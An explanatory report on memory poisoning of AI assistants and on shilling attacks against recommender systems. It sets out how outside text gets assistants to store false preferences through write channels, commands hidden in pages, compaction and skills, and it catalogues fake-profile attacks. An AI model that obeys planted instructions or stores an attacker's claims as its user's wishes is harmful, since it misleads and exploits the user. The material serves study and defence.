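# Poisoning an AI assistant's memory of what its user wants

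## What does an assistant store about its user, and who else can write to it?

In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider gets an AI assistant to store something false or hostile. The stored text then shapes what the assistant does in later sessions, long after the web page or email it came from has gone from view. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* defines memory poisoning as an attack in which an external actor injects unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. Recommender systems, which suggest things like films and products, have had a related problem for more than twenty years. People open fake accounts to push an item up or down the lists of suggestions, a practice that researchers call shilling.

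An assistant's *principal* is the person it acts for, which for a consumer assistant is the user. Its *user model* is everything it has stored or learned about what that person wants, in any form. A *preference memory* is a user model that consists of text entries or summaries that a language model reads in later sessions.

### What the assistants keep

The simplest user model is a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's "legacy saved memories" as separate items, some of which the user asked for and some of which ChatGPT saved unasked as useful context. Microsoft 365 Copilot works in much the same way. Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot automatically saves key information from users' chats. According to Microsoft's instructions for managing those memories, Copilot also merges related ones, updates outdated ones and shows a "Memory updated" notice after a save.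 Claude, Anthropic's assistant, now keeps short files, one per topic. Claude writes these during the conversation, either unprompted or when the user tells it to remember something, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September and whose next conversation starts from the new date.

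A summary is a looser record, a running description of the user that the system rewrites as new chats come in. ChatGPT's newer "improved memory" rewrites it continually, while Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, does so once every 24 hours. Gemini mixes the two forms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) separates instructions that the user gives, which stay until the user deletes them, from "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from past chats. Until recently, users had no easy way to see the result. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 10 November that Google had begun to show it to users, sorted into categories such as work, relationships and preferences, with editing controls and a history of changes. The feature is officially for paying adults in the United States, though Keverenge also found it working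 on a free account elsewhere.

An assistant can also keep old conversations and search them when a question seems to call for it. Claude does this by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the new question. ChatGPT also draws on past chats, though OpenAI notes that it does not search them for every response. An assistant that works this way may have no written record of a preference, in which case the model infers one each time from what the search finds.

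The last form is a list of numbers. A shopping or video service usually represents each customer this way, fitting the numbers to that customer's clicks, purchases and star ratings until they predict the next click reasonably well. The customer cannot open this profile and delete a false line, as they could with a text memory.

### Whose words go in

An assistant's record of its user's preferences can draw on a great deal that other people wrote. OpenAI lists uploaded files and content from connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use. Google says Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can draw on a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search data and YouTube history once the user connects them. At the end of October 2026, Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reported that Copilot's personalisation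 had gained a component, Work Insights, that learns from Teams chats, transcripts and emails. Users and administrators can only turn "Enhanced Personalization" on or off as a whole. Three weeks later, Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) announced updates to Copilot's memory and context that went further in the same direction.

Most of the text in an inbox is written by other people. Companies filter what their assistants store, so not every stranger's email can become a saved preference. Claude does not save information about health, religion or politics by default, and it never saves some things, such as government ID numbers. But these filters sort by subject to protect privacy, so they would not stop a false claim about a user's taste in soft drinks.

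Removing a bad entry can take more than one step. In three of the four products, deleting the conversation that produced an entry does not delete the entry. OpenAI warns of this for ChatGPT's saved memories, Anthropic for Claude's topics, and Microsoft for Copilot's saved memories, which are stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Details that Copilot only inferred from chat history do disappear within seven days if the user deletes every chat that mentioned them. Google tells Gemini users that deleting a chat stops Gemini from personalising with it, but when the information came from a connected app, deleting the original email may have no effect until days later. ChatGPT's visible memory summary may also omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so finding nothing odd in the summary is some evidence, but not proof, that the memory is clean.

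### Writer, retriever, generator

Behind the different products is a common sequence of steps. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe it with three functions and a store of memories $M$. The user's input is a pair, $U = (q, d)$, where $q$ is the request and $d$ is any material that comes with it, such as a document or a web page. A *writer* $W$ looks at the input and at the existing store, and adds entries:

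$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In some later session the user gives a new input $U'$. A *retriever* $R$ selects entries that seem relevant to it, and a *generator* $G$, the language model, produces the answer $y$ with those entries in view:

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

This report uses their simplest example throughout. A user sends a request $q$ asking the assistant to summarise $d$, a marketing page about drinks. The company behind the page has placed text in it to make $W$ store the entry "the user prefers Brand X drinks". Two weeks later, the same user asks for a shopping list for a party. $R$ picks out the entry because it concerns drinks, and $G$ puts Brand X on the list. The user never expressed this preference, and nothing in the second conversation shows where it came from.

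The stored entry is different from the text that plants it. Pulipaka and colleagues write the doctored page as $d \oplus P(m)$, where an otherwise harmless page $d$ is joined to a payload $P$ wrapped around the target memory $m$. A payload that works for one $m$ may work for many, so the same wrapper could carry a claim about drinks or, in their more serious example, a claim that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain outside address.

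The attack succeeds only if $W$ stores the entry, $R$ later selects it, and $G$ acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score an attack by the expected value of a product of three yes-or-no indicators, one for each step, so a failure at any step makes the product zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payload gets its entry stored 90% of the time, the retriever selects a stored entry 60% of the time, and the model acts on a selected entry 70% of the time. The attack then works in $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.7$, or about 38%, of cases. A defender can target whichever of the three rates is easiest to lower. An attack with a high storage rate may still do little harm if the stored entries are rarely selected or acted on.

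The notation is a simplification that fits some products better than others. The union sign means that $W$ only adds entries, whereas Copilot merges and updates its memories. ChatGPT's running summary is hardly a set of entries, and a planted claim that has blended into a paragraph of true ones may be harder to find and remove. Retrieval also varies. Many systems turn each entry and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. Such a system would retrieve an entry about drinks for a question about a party, but not for one about tax. Claude's older memory, by contrast, supplied its synthesis as context to every new conversation outside a project. Retrieval from that kind of memory is close to automatic, so an attacker has little need to make a planted entry match the user's question.

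Systems also differ in what serves as $W$. In the design that Pulipaka and colleagues call tool-based, the assistant's own model writes its memories by calling a memory tool while it answers, much as it might call a search tool. They place ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group. In the other design, the model only answers, and a separate *memory manager*, such as the one in the software Mem0, processes the exchange and extracts what seems worth keeping.

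With a tool-based writer, the attacker has to get the main model to make the call, and a model trained well to resist manipulation may decline. With a separate manager, the main model doesn't make that decision, so the assistant can summarise the drinks page sensibly and the manager can still store the line about Brand X. The manager also tends to run after the conversation, on its own schedule. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by then the hostile text is already in the material it processes, so a defence that works during the conversation can no longer stop it. Commercial products don't always fit clearly into one design. ChatGPT's continually updated summary, for example, looks from the outside more like a manager's work than a series of deliberate saves.

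### Why a stranger's text can act as a command

This matters mainly because the memory writer can't tell the user's words from a web page's. The standard name for this failure is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone places text in outside content and a language model that reads the content follows the text as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content &amp; prompt injection* compares the threat to phishing and malware, and describes a user who receives malicious content and then unintentionally refers to it in a prompt.

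Ordinary software usually keeps instructions separate from data. An email program can display a message that reads "delete all your files" without deleting anything, because the program's instructions are its code and the message is only data to show on a screen. A language model has no such separation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the form of the input, because the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Developers add markers to show which part is which, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn to respect them. Training makes the model more likely to ignore a command inside a web page, but the command can still work.

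Dash and colleagues also describe a second weakness, which matters more for memory. Even when no text is written as a command, a model that has read several sources together cannot reliably tell afterwards which one a claim came from. An attacker can therefore plant a plausible statement about the user among true ones, and the assistant can store it, without its context, because it looks worth keeping. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and that they retrieve entries without checking. ChatGPT partly addresses this because it can show, below a response, the past chat, file or email that contributed to it, but OpenAI says that the list may not include every factor.

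### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The usual one for memory poisoning gives the attacker limited abilities. In the version of Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker has no access to the model's weights, the developer's instructions, the writer or the retriever, cannot read or edit the store, and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker controls only something the assistant will read, such as a page, a shared document, an email or a code repository. Dash and colleagues assume nearly the same, and add that the attacker cannot impersonate the user and does not know which model is in use.

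The Brand X marketers fit this description. They publish the page once and wait, without knowing who will visit it or what the visitor's assistant already stores. Earlier work often assumed an attacker with far more knowledge or access, in some cases direct access to the memory. Results that assume direct access are less relevant to a consumer product, because an intruder with that access would have simpler options than planting a preference for a drink.

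One method already in use is hard to fit to the definition. Microsoft's researchers found ordinary companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The company still has no access to the account or the store, but its text arrives in the box where the user types, the one channel that Dash and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach. A system that trusts all text from the user's side, and no other text, would let this instruction in.

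### Collaborative filtering, the older case

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the ratings of other people with similar tastes. The data form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because nobody has tried everything, and the task is to fill them in. The classic method looks for nearest neighbours. To predict how user $u$ would rate item $i$, the system compares $u$'s row with every other row, usually by the correlation between the ratings that two users have in common, and takes the set $N$ of the most similar users who have rated $i$. It then starts from $u$'s average rating $\bar r_u$ and shifts it by how far each neighbour $v$ rated the item above or below that neighbour's own average, with more weight for a greater similarity $s(u,v)$:

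$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in N} s(u,v)\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v \in N} |s(u,v)|}$$

Suppose Ann's ratings average 3 out of 5 and she has never tried Brand X. Her two nearest neighbours, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, also average 3, and they gave Brand X a 5 and a 4. The shift from Ann's average is $(0.9 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1)/1.5 = 1.6$, so the system predicts she would give it 4.6.

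The system predicts Ann's rating of the drink from rows that other people filled in, without asking her, and on an open website anyone can add a row. A marketer for Brand X could raise her predicted rating without accessing her account by opening accounts with ratings like hers and giving the drink a 5 from each. Memory poisoning is similar in that an outsider changes a system's estimate of what its user wants, through a channel that the system has to leave open to be useful. Recommender security is a much older field, with catalogues of attacks, statistics for spotting fake profiles and algorithms that tolerate some of them, so it is the obvious place to look for tools. However, the marketer's ratings stay in separate rows from Ann's, while the planted sentence about Brand X goes into the user's own record and reads as if the user had said it.

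## How do shilling attacks corrupt a recommender system?

A shilling attacker puts most of their effort into rating products other than Brand X, because a fake account influences Ann's suggestions only if it is one of her nearest neighbours.

### What goes into a fake profile

A profile is one user's row in the ratings matrix, with a slot for every item in the catalogue. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, sort the slots of a fake profile into four groups. The *target item* gets the highest possible rating in a push attack, which promotes it, or the lowest in a nuke attack, which demotes it. *Selected items* are a small set that the attacker chooses deliberately, such as bestsellers that nearly everyone has rated. The attacker also rates *filler items* so that the profile overlaps with many real ones and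 looks ordinary. The fake user leaves the remaining *unrated items* blank, as real users do with most of a catalogue. A fake profile promoting Brand X might give 5s to Brand X and two famous colas, give middling ratings to forty other drinks, and leave several hundred blank.

The classic attacks differ mainly in how they choose the selected and filler items and what ratings they give them. Two numbers describe their scale. *Attack size* is the number of fake profiles as a share of all profiles in the system, and *filler size* is the number of filler items in a fake profile as a share of its slots. If $U_a$ is the set of fake users, $n$ the total number of profiles, $I_F$ the set of filler items and $m$ the number of items in the catalogue, then

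$$\text{attack size} = \frac{|U_a|}{n}, \qquad \text{filler size} = \frac{|I_F|}{m}$$

Papers measure the size of an attack slightly differently. Gu and colleagues give the number of fake profiles as a percentage of real users only, so their 5% means five fakes for every hundred real customers. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (a workshop paper from August 2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues treat both the number of fake profiles and the number of ratings in each as effort for the attacker, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up profiles. An attack that needs only a few short profiles is more practical to run and harder to detect.

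### Prediction shift and hit ratio

Mobasher and colleagues measure an attack's success in two ways. *Prediction shift* is the average change in the rating that the system predicts for the target. Write $\hat r_{u,i}$ for the prediction before the attack and $\hat r'_{u,i}$ for the prediction after it. Over a set $U$ of real users, the shift for item $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \left(\hat r'_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,i}\right)$$

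*Hit ratio* is the share of those users who find the target in their top $N$ recommendations. Let $H_{u,i}$ be 1 if item $i$ is in user $u$'s list and 0 if it isn't:

$$\text{HitRatio}_i = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}$$

The two can differ. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, point out that moving a prediction from 2 to 3 matters far less than moving it from 4 to 5, because an item with a predicted 3 seldom makes the recommendation lists that a marketer cares about.

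### Alice's new neighbour

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (January 2005), give a small worked example. Alice has rated four books at an online shop, and an author named Eve wants the shop to recommend her own book, Item6, to Alice. The shop has seven other real users. Eve adds five fakes, which mostly copy the ratings of real people and then give her book the top score. These are the rows that matter, on a scale from 0 to 1:

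| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | ? | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User3 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| User2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 |
| Attack1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Attack4 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

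Before the attack, Alice's nearest neighbour is User3, with a correlation of 0.97. User3 hated Item6, so a system that copies the nearest neighbour's rating predicts 0.0 for Alice. Attack1 has the same ratings as Alice for the other books. Its correlation with her is 1.0, so adding it to the database makes it her nearest neighbour and changes the prediction to 1.0.

The attack still affects Alice when the system consults more neighbours. Her three nearest are now Attack1, Attack4 and User3, and the average of their ratings, weighted by correlation, is about 0.67, compared with about 0.11 for her three nearest real users.

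### What the attacker has to know

Eve could hardly know Alice's ratings this exactly. Burke and colleagues call her method a *perfect-knowledge attack*, in which the fakes match the real profiles in everything except their bias towards one item, and they doubt that a real attacker could manage it. Its use is as an upper benchmark. The other classic attacks make do with less information:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Selected items | Filler items |
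|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The average and spread of all ratings | None | Random ratings around the overall average |
| Average | The average rating of each filler item | None | Random ratings around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are bestsellers | Bestsellers, at the top rating | As in the random attack |
| Segment | What a certain group of customers likes | That group's favourites, at the top rating | Lowest rating |
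| Consistency, or favourite item | What one particular user likes | That user's favourites, at the top rating | Varied or lowest ratings |
| Love/hate (nuke) | Nothing | None | Top rating |

The random attack is easy to mount because an outsider can estimate the overall average from a sample of ratings, but it is fairly weak. The average attack does more damage but requires the average rating of every filler item. Many sites display these averages, and Lam and Riedl note that anyone can look them up for films on the Internet Movie Database. Mobasher and colleagues found that, against a system that compares users, the average attack can work just as well when the fake profiles rate only a small part of the catalogue.

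A bandwagon attacker needs no data from the site. A few bestsellers attract a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile full of bestsellers overlaps with almost every user's profile. Burke and colleagues add that the fake profiles don't need to rate these items highly, because the attack relies on most users having some opinion of them. In Mobasher and colleagues' tests on systems that compare users, the bandwagon attack performed about as well as the average attack.

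An attacker can turn most of these methods into nuke attacks by giving the target the lowest rating instead of the highest. Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, describes the simplest as the love/hate attack, which gives the target the lowest rating and every filler item the highest. Gu and colleagues also list a reverse bandwagon attack, which ties the target to widely disliked items instead of popular ones.

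Most of the classic fake profiles resemble an average customer. Seminario tried imitating "power users" instead, the people whose ratings have the most influence on what others see. On film and music data, these profiles significantly affected predictions and top lists even when they made up 5% of users or less.

### Six ways to describe an attack

Knowledge is one of six dimensions on which Lam and Riedl compare attacks. Another is *intent*. An attacker may want to push an item, nuke it, or spoil the recommendations in general so that customers lose trust and leave. The *targets* are the items and the users whose lists the attacker wants to change. Narrow targeting can be safer for the attacker, because a classical music lover who suddenly gets a heavy metal album may become suspicious. *Cost* covers the number of accounts and ratings, the research, and obstacles such as puzzles meant to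 block automated sign-ups.

*Algorithm dependence* is the degree to which an attack exploits one kind of recommender. A specialised attack should need fewer resources for the same effect, but the attacker must know which algorithm the site runs. Burke and colleagues describe a *probing attack*, in which the attacker tries to identify the algorithm by making a series of small attacks and checking how the recommendations change after each one. The last dimension is *detectability*, which is how easily the operator and users can detect the attack. Lam and Riedl expected it to change quickly, as it had with spam email.

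### The 2004 experiment

Lam and Riedl worked at GroupLens, the research group that ran the film recommendation site MovieLens. They used 999,799 real ratings, from 1 to 5, that 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, at most about 1.3% of the number of real users.

One type of fake user, the RandomBot, drew its ratings from a bell curve centred on the overall mean of 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The other, the AverageBot, used the same spread but centred each rating on that film's average. Both types rated every film on the site, because the systems under test gave little weight to neighbours who had rated few of the same films.

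Lam and Riedl tried these fakes on two algorithms. The *user-based* one was a tuned version of the nearest-neighbour method that predicted Ann's rating of Brand X, with up to 20 neighbours. The *item-based* one compares columns of the matrix instead of rows. To predict how user $u$ would rate item $i$, it takes the set $J$ of items that $u$ has rated and that are most similar to $i$, and averages $u$'s own ratings of them, weighted by the similarity $s(i,j)$:

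$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s(i,j)\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} s(i,j)}$$

Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two algorithms, two types of fake, two aims and three attack sizes. To measure the effect on recommendation lists, they counted how many of the 22 target films appeared on average in a user's top 40. They chose 40 because the median MovieLens user stopped browsing within the first 40 films. Before any attack, the average was 0.57 for the user-based system and 0.24 for the item-based one. The results below are for attacks with 100 fakes. A positive shift is in the direction the attacker wanted, and a negative shift means that the attack backfired.

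| System and fakes | Push: prediction shift | Push: change in top-40 count | Nuke: prediction shift | Nuke: change in top-40 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, RandomBot | 0.830 | +1,649% | 0.759 | −32% |
| User-based, AverageBot | 1.300 | +1,918% | 0.956 | −75% |
| Item-based, RandomBot | 0.069 | +229% | −0.092 | +333% |
| Item-based, AverageBot | 0.471 | +117% | 0.361 | −71% |

In the user-based system, the average number of target films in each user's top 40 rose by 1,918%, from 0.57 to about 11.5, which was more than half of the targets. A small attack was nearly as effective at changing predictions. Adding 25 AverageBots, or one for every 300 real users, raised the target's predicted rating by 1.03 points on a five-point scale. Lam and Riedl repeated some runs with 500 neighbours instead of 20, in case the smaller neighbourhood was letting fakes crowd out real users, but the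 larger one was slightly easier to attack.

The item-based system resisted the attacks much better, and its large percentage changes were from a very low base. After the strongest push, the average user's top 40 contained less than one target film. The choice of measure also matters, because AverageBots shifted the system's predictions almost seven times as far as RandomBots did but got fewer target films onto the lists. In the RandomBot nuke attack, the films that the fake users tried to demote appeared more often, and Lam and Riedl were not sure why.

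Operators commonly track mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, but Lam and Riedl judged the evidence insufficient to say whether this would reveal an attack. No attack increased the error by more than 0.023 of a point, while other research had found that people could notice a shift of a whole point across many items. But some of the increases were as large as the differences that researchers call significant when they compare algorithms. Lam and Riedl also admitted that their own fake users would be easy to find in another way, since no real person rates 3,404 films.

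In the user-based system, films with few ratings were easiest to push onto people's lists. A new product starts with few ratings, and its maker has the most to gain from early attention, so Lam and Riedl advised operators to seed new items with ratings from critics or other trusted people.

### Attacks built for item-based systems

Lam and Riedl also advised preferring item-based filtering. An attacker can write a whole user row, but can only add entries to an item's column, which real users have already partly filled. In Burke and colleagues' bookshop example, the five fake profiles that worked against the user-based system made Item6 less similar to the books Alice liked.

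The advice did not hold for long, because Burke and colleagues' consistency attack exploits the way item-based systems measure similarity. These systems usually subtract each user's average rating before comparing items, so two items count as similar when the same people rate both above or both below their own average. The attack's fake profiles always give Item6 and Alice's favourite books the same high rating, and vary their ratings of the books she likes less. In the example, the similarity between Item6 and Alice's favourite, Item1, rose from −0.78 to 0.77. But the similarity between Item6 and Item4, which she also liked, fell from 0.38 to 0.11. The attack also required detailed knowledge of one person's tastes and a new set of fake profiles for each victim.

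Mobasher and colleagues made the idea practical by aiming it at a group. They used 100,000 MovieLens ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and defined a segment as the users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five well-known horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*). The fake profiles gave top ratings to three of these films and to the target film, and the lowest rating to everything else. The average attack on the same item-based system had put the target in the top 50 for fewer than 3% of users. The segment attack had a much higher hit ratio among the horror fans, even when only 1% of profiles were fake, and a smaller effect on everyone else. It also strongly affected people who had liked just two of the five films. Results were similar for a second segment, fans of Harrison Ford.

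This attack is better for a seller because it puts the product in front of the people most likely to buy it. It also takes little research, since lists of popular horror films are public.

### Computing the best fake profile

These results are more than twenty years old. Many of the recommenders that researchers have attacked since then use methods such as *matrix factorisation* instead of looking for neighbours. Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's list by the item's list, number by number, and adds up the results. Fake ratings enter the training data and pull the learned numbers towards values that suit the attacker.

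A fixed recipe such as the bandwagon attack is only a guess about which ratings will pull hardest. An attacker can compute them instead. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $D$ be the real data, $D_a$ the fake data, $\Theta$ the numbers the recommender learns, $L$ the error it minimises in training, and $A$ a score for how well the attack does, such as the target's position in people's lists:

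$$\max_{D_a} \; A(D, D_a, \Theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L(\Theta; D, D_a)$$

The inner problem is to train the recommender as usual on the polluted data, and the outer problem is to find more effective fake ratings. In the simplest version, the attacker trains a copy of the recommender, works out how a small change to each fake rating would alter the score, changes the ratings to improve it, and trains again.

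Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, trace this approach for matrix factorisation to Li and colleagues, who proposed two algorithms, PGA and SGLD, in 2016. PGA, or projected gradient ascent, follows the procedure above and moves any rating outside the permitted range back into it. Both are *white-box* attacks, meaning the attacker knows the victim's algorithm and its learned parameters. Few outsiders know these, so later researchers ran the calculation on a stand-in model trained on data they could collect, or used a program that adjusts its fakes by trial and error, based on the recommendations that come back.

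*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new attacks using the same number of fake profiles. One test used 100,000 MovieLens ratings, a matrix-factorisation recommender and unpopular target films. With no attack, a target film appeared in the top ten for 1.8 out of every 1,000 users. The random attack raised this to 4.1, the bandwagon attack to 6.2 and PGA to 11.5. PGA, which calculates its fake ratings, therefore reached nearly twice as many users as the best simple attack in that comparison, but about 99% of users still did not have the film in their top ten.

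### Fake customers written by language models

An attacker can also use a language model to invent customers, because the model can predict fairly well what sort of person buys a large curved monitor and what else that person might own. Agent4SR, an attack built by Gu and colleagues in 2025, prompts GPT-4o-mini to describe a plausible fan of the target product, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. It then asks the model, in that role, whether it would like the product, and starts again if the answer is no. The fake customer browses what the site shows, picks items that suit the invented personality, rates them and writes reviews. The reviews mention qualities that the other items share with the target, so to promote the monitor, a review of a game controller might emphasize how immersive it is.

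The researchers tested Agent4SR on Amazon reviews of books, car products and pet supplies, with 5% fake profiles. It often had only a small advantage over older attacks when the recommender used only ratings. With one such recommender, Agent4SR and the segment attack of 2005 each put the target book in the top ten for 18.9% of users. On pet supplies, the segment attack did better, reaching 11.6% of users against Agent4SR's 9.3%. Agent4SR's fake reviews helped more with recommenders that also used text. With one of these, its hit ratio for books was 1.1%, against 0.7% for the best rival, and it fell to 0.7% without the reviews. Customers with the fewest ratings were the most exposed, probably because the recommender has the least data about them.

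Agent4SR's fake accounts act separately. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, AGAS, a coordinating model runs the fake accounts as a team. Some explore how the site responds, some build up an innocent history, some promote the target, and those that have begun to look suspicious pause. The coordinator sees only the recommendations shown to its fake accounts. It changes the plan when progress stalls or the site seems to be discarding ratings. In the MovieLens test above, AGAS got the target into the top-ten recommendations for 40 of every 1,000 users, compared with 13.6 for the best earlier attack. Detectors that caught most of the earlier fakes missed most of AGAS's.

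Researchers have also begun to attack recommenders that are language models. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker opens a few fake accounts and can request a limited number of recommendations, but can't see the model or the operator's instructions to it. *VirusCascade* (2026) attacks three recommenders in which every user and every item is an agent with a memory in ordinary language. This is closer to attacking an assistant's memory, because the attacker tries to influence written descriptions of taste and not just a table of ratings. The tests used four sets of Amazon reviews and ranked only 100 items for each user, far fewer than a shop's catalogue contains.

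### How little anyone has measured on live sites

All of these success rates come from experiments in which researchers add fake rows to a stored public dataset, retrain a recommender and measure what changed. These experiments are good for comparing attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often the attacks work on a real shop, which may limit new accounts, discard suspicious ratings and retrain on its own schedule. Gu and colleagues had to simulate which products the site would show to their fake accounts, because they were working with a stored dataset instead of a live site.

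The size of the site is another difficulty. A 1% attack takes about ten accounts in a dataset of 943 people, but it would take a million on a site with 100 million customers. No published test shows whether a much smaller share would be enough. Seminario, whose datasets were also small by commercial standards, called for experiments with millions of users.

Direct evidence of shilling is mostly anecdotal. Seminario recounts that Amazon once had to remove a link that recommended a sex manual to people looking at a Christian televangelist's spiritual guide, and that eBay caught users buying good ratings from one another. He wrote that, as of 2015, researchers had not studied attacks on recommenders "in the wild", and operators were unwilling to share details for security, privacy and business reasons. Unlike most researchers, Lam and Riedl ran a live site, MovieLens. A long-standing user was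 convinced that people were shilling new films there, so the two researchers searched the ratings for signs of it and found none.

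## How does a false preference get into an assistant's memory?

A marketer can attack a recommender by opening accounts and entering fake ratings, but has no access to an assistant's memory and so must get the assistant itself to write the false entry. Dash and colleagues studied how outsiders do this to *agents*, which are assistants that can also take actions such as sending email or running programs. They describe four *write channels*, or routes by which content becomes a stored memory.

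Each channel has a trigger, which starts a possible write to memory, and a "write authority", which decides what is written. In the paper's notation, channel $C_i$ has a trigger condition $\tau_i$ and a decision function $\phi_i : \mathcal{C} \to \{0,1\}$. The function takes the context, meaning everything in the model's input at that moment, and returns 1 if the agent should write and 0 if it shouldn't.

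### Four write channels

The simplest channel is an explicit command to remember something. The agent stores the stated text without reasoning about it, so whoever wrote the command decides what is saved. Users rely on this channel when they tell an assistant that they have become vegetarian. Text on a web page can also trigger a save if the model mistakes it for a request from its user. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons used this channel by putting their command in the visitor's own text box.

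Many agents also have a standing write policy, a line in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) telling the model to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything the agent reads during a task can then trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy. Dash and colleagues found a vague policy of this kind in a 2026 version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. HERMES, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, has a more detailed one. According to the company's *Persistent Memory*, HERMES saves preferences, corrections, working conventions and finished jobs without being asked.

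In *compaction*, the agent condenses a conversation into a shorter record when the conversation ends or nears the limit on how much text the model can process at once. This requires neither a command nor a judgement that something is worth saving. The content of the record depends on the developer's prompt for summarising and on how the model carries it out. Such prompts typically don't ask the model to keep the user's words apart from everyone else's. An attacker can also influence the timing by making a document long enough that the agent reaches its limit while the hostile claim is still in the text the model is processing. Some agents also save to memory just before compaction. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a silent step at that point that reminds the agent to save important context to its memory files.

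*Compaction Laundering* (2026) contrasts compaction with an ordinary memory manager. A memory manager chooses what to save, so developers can add a check at that step. In compaction, a summariser has to process the whole conversation, and it loses track of sources as it condenses the text. Every long session is compacted, so the risk extends to agents that have no memory feature.

The last channel turns experience into procedures. HERMES can write a "skill", a file of steps that it follows when a similar task comes up. An event such as a new sequence of steps, a recovery from an error, a correction from the user or a successful finish prompts the model to decide whether the steps are worth saving for reuse. If it saves them, any step that came from an attacker goes into the file too. HERMES also revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed,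 so later versions can depend on the hostile step. A user who asks the agent to save a task as a skill is using the explicit-instruction channel, because the channels differ in what starts the write, not in what the agent stores.

Three of the four channels work without a command to remember. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore includes in the attack surface anything an agent observes that can influence what it stores.

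### Six kinds of attack text

Dash and colleagues sort attacks into six classes and group the classes by signal strength. *Strong-signal* attacks contain a pattern, usually a command, that a filter could find in the raw text. *Weak-signal* attacks read like ordinary information.

They count three classes as strong. *Explicit command insertion* places an instruction in a page, document or email that tells the agent to save something. Typical signs are verbs of remembering, statements framed as the user's preference, and phrases about what to do from now on. *Conditional command insertion* makes the instruction depend on a common reply such as "yes". The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, the user agrees to something that sounds harmless, and the agent then saves the attacker's claim. *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim at least three times, often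 in different words and in different parts of a document, because a model condensing a long text tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

The weak-signal attacks contain no command. *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a falsehood as a fact about the world or the user, and the agent saves it because it looks like something its policy covers. The drinks page from earlier could falsely mention in passing what the user's household buys. *False precedent insertion* imitates the agent's records of past work, with a task, a method and a good outcome. A fake record of a successful party order that included Brand X could lead the agent to repeat the order. *Skill-procedure insertion* hides an extra step in a task the agent is likely to turn into a skill. For example, a party-planning routine could include a visit to Brand X's online shop.

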